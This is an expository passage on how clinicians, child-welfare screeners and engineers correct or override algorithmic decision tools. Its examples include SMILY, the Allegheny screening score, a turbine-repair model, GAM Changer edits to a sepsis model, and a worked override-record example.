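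Some interfaces let professionals specify what matters in a case and rerun the software. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes one built for pathologists, called SMILY. A pathologist gives it a picture of tissue, and it finds similar pictures from past patients, along with their diagnoses. She might use it when she can't decide between two grades of prostate cancer. But the picture alone doesn't specify which similarities matter to her, so the software may match the inflammation when she is interested in the glands.

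She can correct this in SMILY by cropping the picture to the part that matters, marking good examples among the results, or moving a slider for a concept such as "fused glands". A neural network has already turned every picture into a list of 128 numbers, and similar pictures have similar lists. The software uses pictures that users have labelled as containing fused glands to learn which direction in those numbers corresponds to the concept. Moving the slider shifts the search in that direction without changing the network.

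In two evaluations, pathologists found the results more useful and trusted the software more than with an ordinary search screen. Their diagnoses were neither less nor more accurate, so the increase in trust is a mixed result. The pathologists also used the controls to investigate the algorithm and work out whether a mistake was the software's or their own. Allegheny's call screeners did something similar, with much worse tools, when they left out a relative and reran the score.

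A pathologist could also move the slider until every result agreed with her first idea. The pathologists who helped design SMILY asked for pictures that looked similar but had different diagnoses to avoid this. The software could keep a few of these in the results whatever the settings. The software would also have to save her crops and examples, with her reasons, for a colleague to learn anything from her search.

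### Why child-welfare workers doubted similar cases

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) discussed ten possible changes to Allegheny's tool with 12 call screeners and supervisors. Their paper, *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, is a companion to their study of how the county's workers used the tool's score. The workers reacted to sketches and descriptions rather than working software, and few saw every idea. The table gives their answers on five of the ten changes.

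| Proposed change | Workers who expected it to help | Their conditions or doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Let workers add or remove inputs and see the new score | 8 of 8 | Supervisors should see both scores |
| Point out facts that the worker may have overlooked | 6 of 7 | Workers need the details behind each fact |
| List facts the tool used and facts it lacks | 6 of 8 | Workers also want the weights |
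| Show outcomes of similar past cases | 6 of 9 | The cases may not be comparable |
| Show workers the results of their own decisions | 4 of 6 | Managers might use the results against them |

Workers liked being able to change the inputs because the county made them include people who had little to do with the child's safety, such as dead relatives. One supervisor mentioned a father who went to jail ten years ago. The tool's data include the jail term but don't show that he has since rebuilt his life.

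The workers suggested safeguards against gaming. Two call screeners wanted supervisors to see the original score beside the adjusted one, and one supervisor wanted a written reason for each change. With those safeguards, the control would show the worker how much the old jail term mattered and give the county a record of the inputs that workers considered misleading.

Workers disagreed about whether they should be shown similar past cases. Some thought these would make decisions more consistent and give them evidence for a recommendation. Others rejected the idea, including a supervisor who said, "I'm not dealing with your neighbor." Workers also doubted that the software would match families on what mattered, and worried that copying old decisions would entrench old biases. *Sibyl* (2021) describes another set of screens for child-welfare work. Screeners there raised the same worry about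 bias, and the designers dropped the idea from the decision tool. County officials still thought it could be useful afterwards for investigating odd predictions.

The supervisor's objection goes too far, because an experienced worker's own hunches are also based on other families. The remaining doubts are stronger, and they help explain why pathologists found similar cases more useful. A pathologist can judge for herself how alike two pictures of tissue are, but a call screener who reads "mother's fourth referral" can't tell whether four people saw injuries or one angry neighbour called four times. Past outcomes also differ between the two fields, because removals partly reflect earlier workers' choices. Showing them to today's worker could lead her to repeat an earlier mistake.

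Workers had similarly mixed feelings about a curve showing how uncertain the score was. They preferred a warning that a case was unusual, with the reasons. One worker remembered a child with serious behavioural health problems whose score was low because the treatment records were in another county. She knew about the treatment, and with a warning about missing records she would have understood why the score didn't match her own judgment.

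### Corrections and edits after the decision

After a professional makes a decision, the software can prompt her for relevant information it lacked. Some interfaces have nowhere to enter it. Xu and colleagues list the main data routes for their diabetic retinopathy website, and none accepts a correction, so a doctor who knows that a result is wrong has to report it another way.

*Scalable and Data-Driven Decision Support in the Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul Process* (Zhu, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accepts corrections from engineers who repair gas-turbine parts. The paper's web references date from May 2022, so the system may be older than the publication date suggests.

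Traditionally, an engineer looks up each defect in a manual. If the manual doesn't cover it, experts decide whether to use the part as it is, rework it or scrap it, and they add what they learned to the manual every year or two. The new system fits decision trees, a readable kind of model, to those past decisions and suggests one of the three options. An engineer who disagrees enters a correction, which the software stores with the original prediction and uses when retraining the model. Her knowledge could then reach colleagues long before the next edition of the manual.

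The system is designed to favour caution. In the paper's example, it estimates a 40% chance that "use as is" is right, 22% for "rework" and 38% for "scrap". It suggests scrapping the part because that is the most serious option and its probability is above the 30% threshold. This rule reduced the share of predictions that were too lenient from 8% to 5%. An engineer who doesn't know the rule might "correct" the suggestion to the most likely option. If many engineers did this, retraining could gradually undo the caution the company chose.

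Zhu and colleagues tested the system's predictions and speed, but not whether corrections improved it. They judged its predictions against earlier expert decisions. If experts had been scrapping sound parts, the system would have learned the same error, and the test would have counted it as correct. More corrections from those experts wouldn't reveal the problem, since nobody can find out how long a scrapped part would have lasted.

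Experts can also change a model directly if they can read it. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built GAM Changer for generalized additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each input:

log odds = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

Here β₀ is a constant, and each *f* is a curve that gives the contribution of one input, such as temperature. A doctor can look at a curve and redraw part of it without changing the others.

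A doctor on the research team used GAM Changer on a model that predicted whether a hospital would treat a child for sepsis, built with data on 26,564 children. The temperature curve was mostly sensible, with higher risks for fever and very low temperatures. But it had a peak near 96°F that made no medical sense, and a dip between 103°F and 104°F. The team suspected doctors had delayed treating some children in that range while they waited to see whether fever medicine worked. The doctor flattened the dip so that these children wouldn't look healthier than they were, and smoothed out the peak.

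GAM Changer records the time of every edit and has a space for the reason, and anyone can undo the edit. It immediately recalculates the model's performance, including for subgroups such as girls. It also shows what else the affected patients have in common. For example, an edit for very old patients affects more women than men. The user must review and confirm all the edits before saving the model. Wang and colleagues write that a large hospital will adapt the edited sepsis model for use. The doctor who edited it had also trained it and discussed the edits with three other researchers, so an ordinary ward doctor might find editing a model much harder.

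### One override record, from entry to model change

The researchers found the dip by studying the curve. A hospital could also find one in its override records. In this invented example, a four-year-old girl has a temperature of 103.5°F. The model puts her risk at 8.3%, below the 10% that triggers an alert, but her doctor treats her for sepsis anyway and fills in the last three rows of this record.

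| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | 2.1 |
| Recommendation | No alert, risk 8.3% |
| Decision | Treated for sepsis |
| Type of reason | Score too low |
| What I saw | Still 103.5°F two hours after fever medicine, and hard to wake |
| Did the model have this? | Temperature yes, medicine and drowsiness no |

Her entry could be a mistake or a lucky guess, so an analyst looks for others like it. Over six months, doctors have written 40 entries with the reason "score too low". In 14 of them, the child's temperature was between 103°F and 104°F, although only 5% of all the children were in that range.

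The analyst opens the temperature curve with a group of doctors. Temperature adds 1.0 to the log odds just below 103°F but only 0.6 at 103.5°F. For this girl, the constant and the other inputs add up to −3.0, so her log odds are −2.4, which is a risk of 8.3%. If the doctors raise the dip to 1.0, her log odds become −2.0 and her risk 11.9%, which would have triggered an alert.

They test the edit on 5,000 children seen recently, including those whose doctors agreed with the model. It adds 20 alerts. Doctors who read those children's files conclude that four of them had sepsis, so the edit catches four more cases and adds 16 false alarms. A 10% threshold implies that missing a case is nine times as harmful as a false alarm. By that measure, the edit prevents 36 units of harm and adds 16, so the hospital accepts it.

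The doctors had to read the files because the model was trained to predict treatment. If colleagues had delayed treating some children in this range, those children might count as healthy in the records, and a good edit could fail a routine accuracy test. The asthma rule would have passed such a test for much the same reason.

The hospital releases version 2.2, records why it changed the curve, and tells the staff. The edit uses only part of what the doctor wrote. Her note about fever medicine might justify a new input, but the hospital would first have to start collecting that information. Drowsiness may be harder to record consistently, so the hospital might let doctors assess it themselves and add a prompt about it beside the score.

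### Where override records fail

The records may go unread. If a hospital's staff write 3,000 explanations a year and each takes three minutes to read, reading them all takes 150 hours, or about four working weeks. Software can count reasons chosen from a menu, but a menu covers only the problems its designers expected. The analyst needed both parts of the girl's record. The menu choice helped the analyst find similar cases, and the doctor's sentence supplied two facts that no menu was likely to include. An analyst could read every sentence in a group of similar cases like hers and a random sample of the rest.

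Staff may also be afraid to write honestly. Two of the six Allegheny workers who discussed feedback on their decisions feared that managers would use it against them, and workers there already felt pressure not to disagree with the score too often. An override record could add to that pressure if only the people who disagree must explain themselves, because agreeing would be quicker and safer. The number of overrides would then fall, and the county might conclude that the tool had improved.

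The county could reduce this pressure by also asking for reasons on a random sample of decisions that follow the score, and by keeping the records out of routine performance reviews. It shouldn't promise complete secrecy, because reckless overrides can put children in danger. The workers who wanted supervisors to see both scores seemed to accept that much scrutiny.

Even honest corrections can be wrong, and the dog X-rays give some idea of how often. Radiologists who judged first gave final answers that differed from the AI's on 110 of every 1,000 findings. The AI was right on about 940 of those 1,000 and the radiologists on about 900. Every disagreement either fixed an AI error or introduced a new one. Since the radiologists ended up with about 40 more errors than the AI, they were wrong in about 75 of the 110 disagreements and right in about 35.

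Retraining the AI on all those disagreements as if they were corrections would have made the training data worse. The exact share that were right is uncertain, partly because the researchers chose images that experts often dispute and took the majority view as the right answer. But when there are only two possible answers, corrections improve the data only if more than half of them are right. Before retraining, an organisation should put a sample of corrections through the same blind check as reversals. Edits to a model need at least as much care, since a badly drawn curve affects every later patient in that range.

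The remaining problem is the time these forms take. A nurse who overrides ten alerts in a shift and spends two minutes on each form loses 20 minutes that she could have spent with patients. The software can fill in the model version, score, inputs and time, so she only has to choose a reason and write a sentence. Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking radiologists for reasons only when they disagree on a critical finding and the AI's estimate is far from its threshold. That would greatly reduce the number of forms, but no reason would have been requested for the girl with the fever, because her score of 8.3% was close to the 10% threshold. A hospital could also request reasons for a small random sample of the other overrides to catch cases like hers.

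Professionals also need some sign that the forms are worth filling in. The girl's doctor is more likely to write a careful sentence next time if she learns that the hospital changed the curve after reading her last one.
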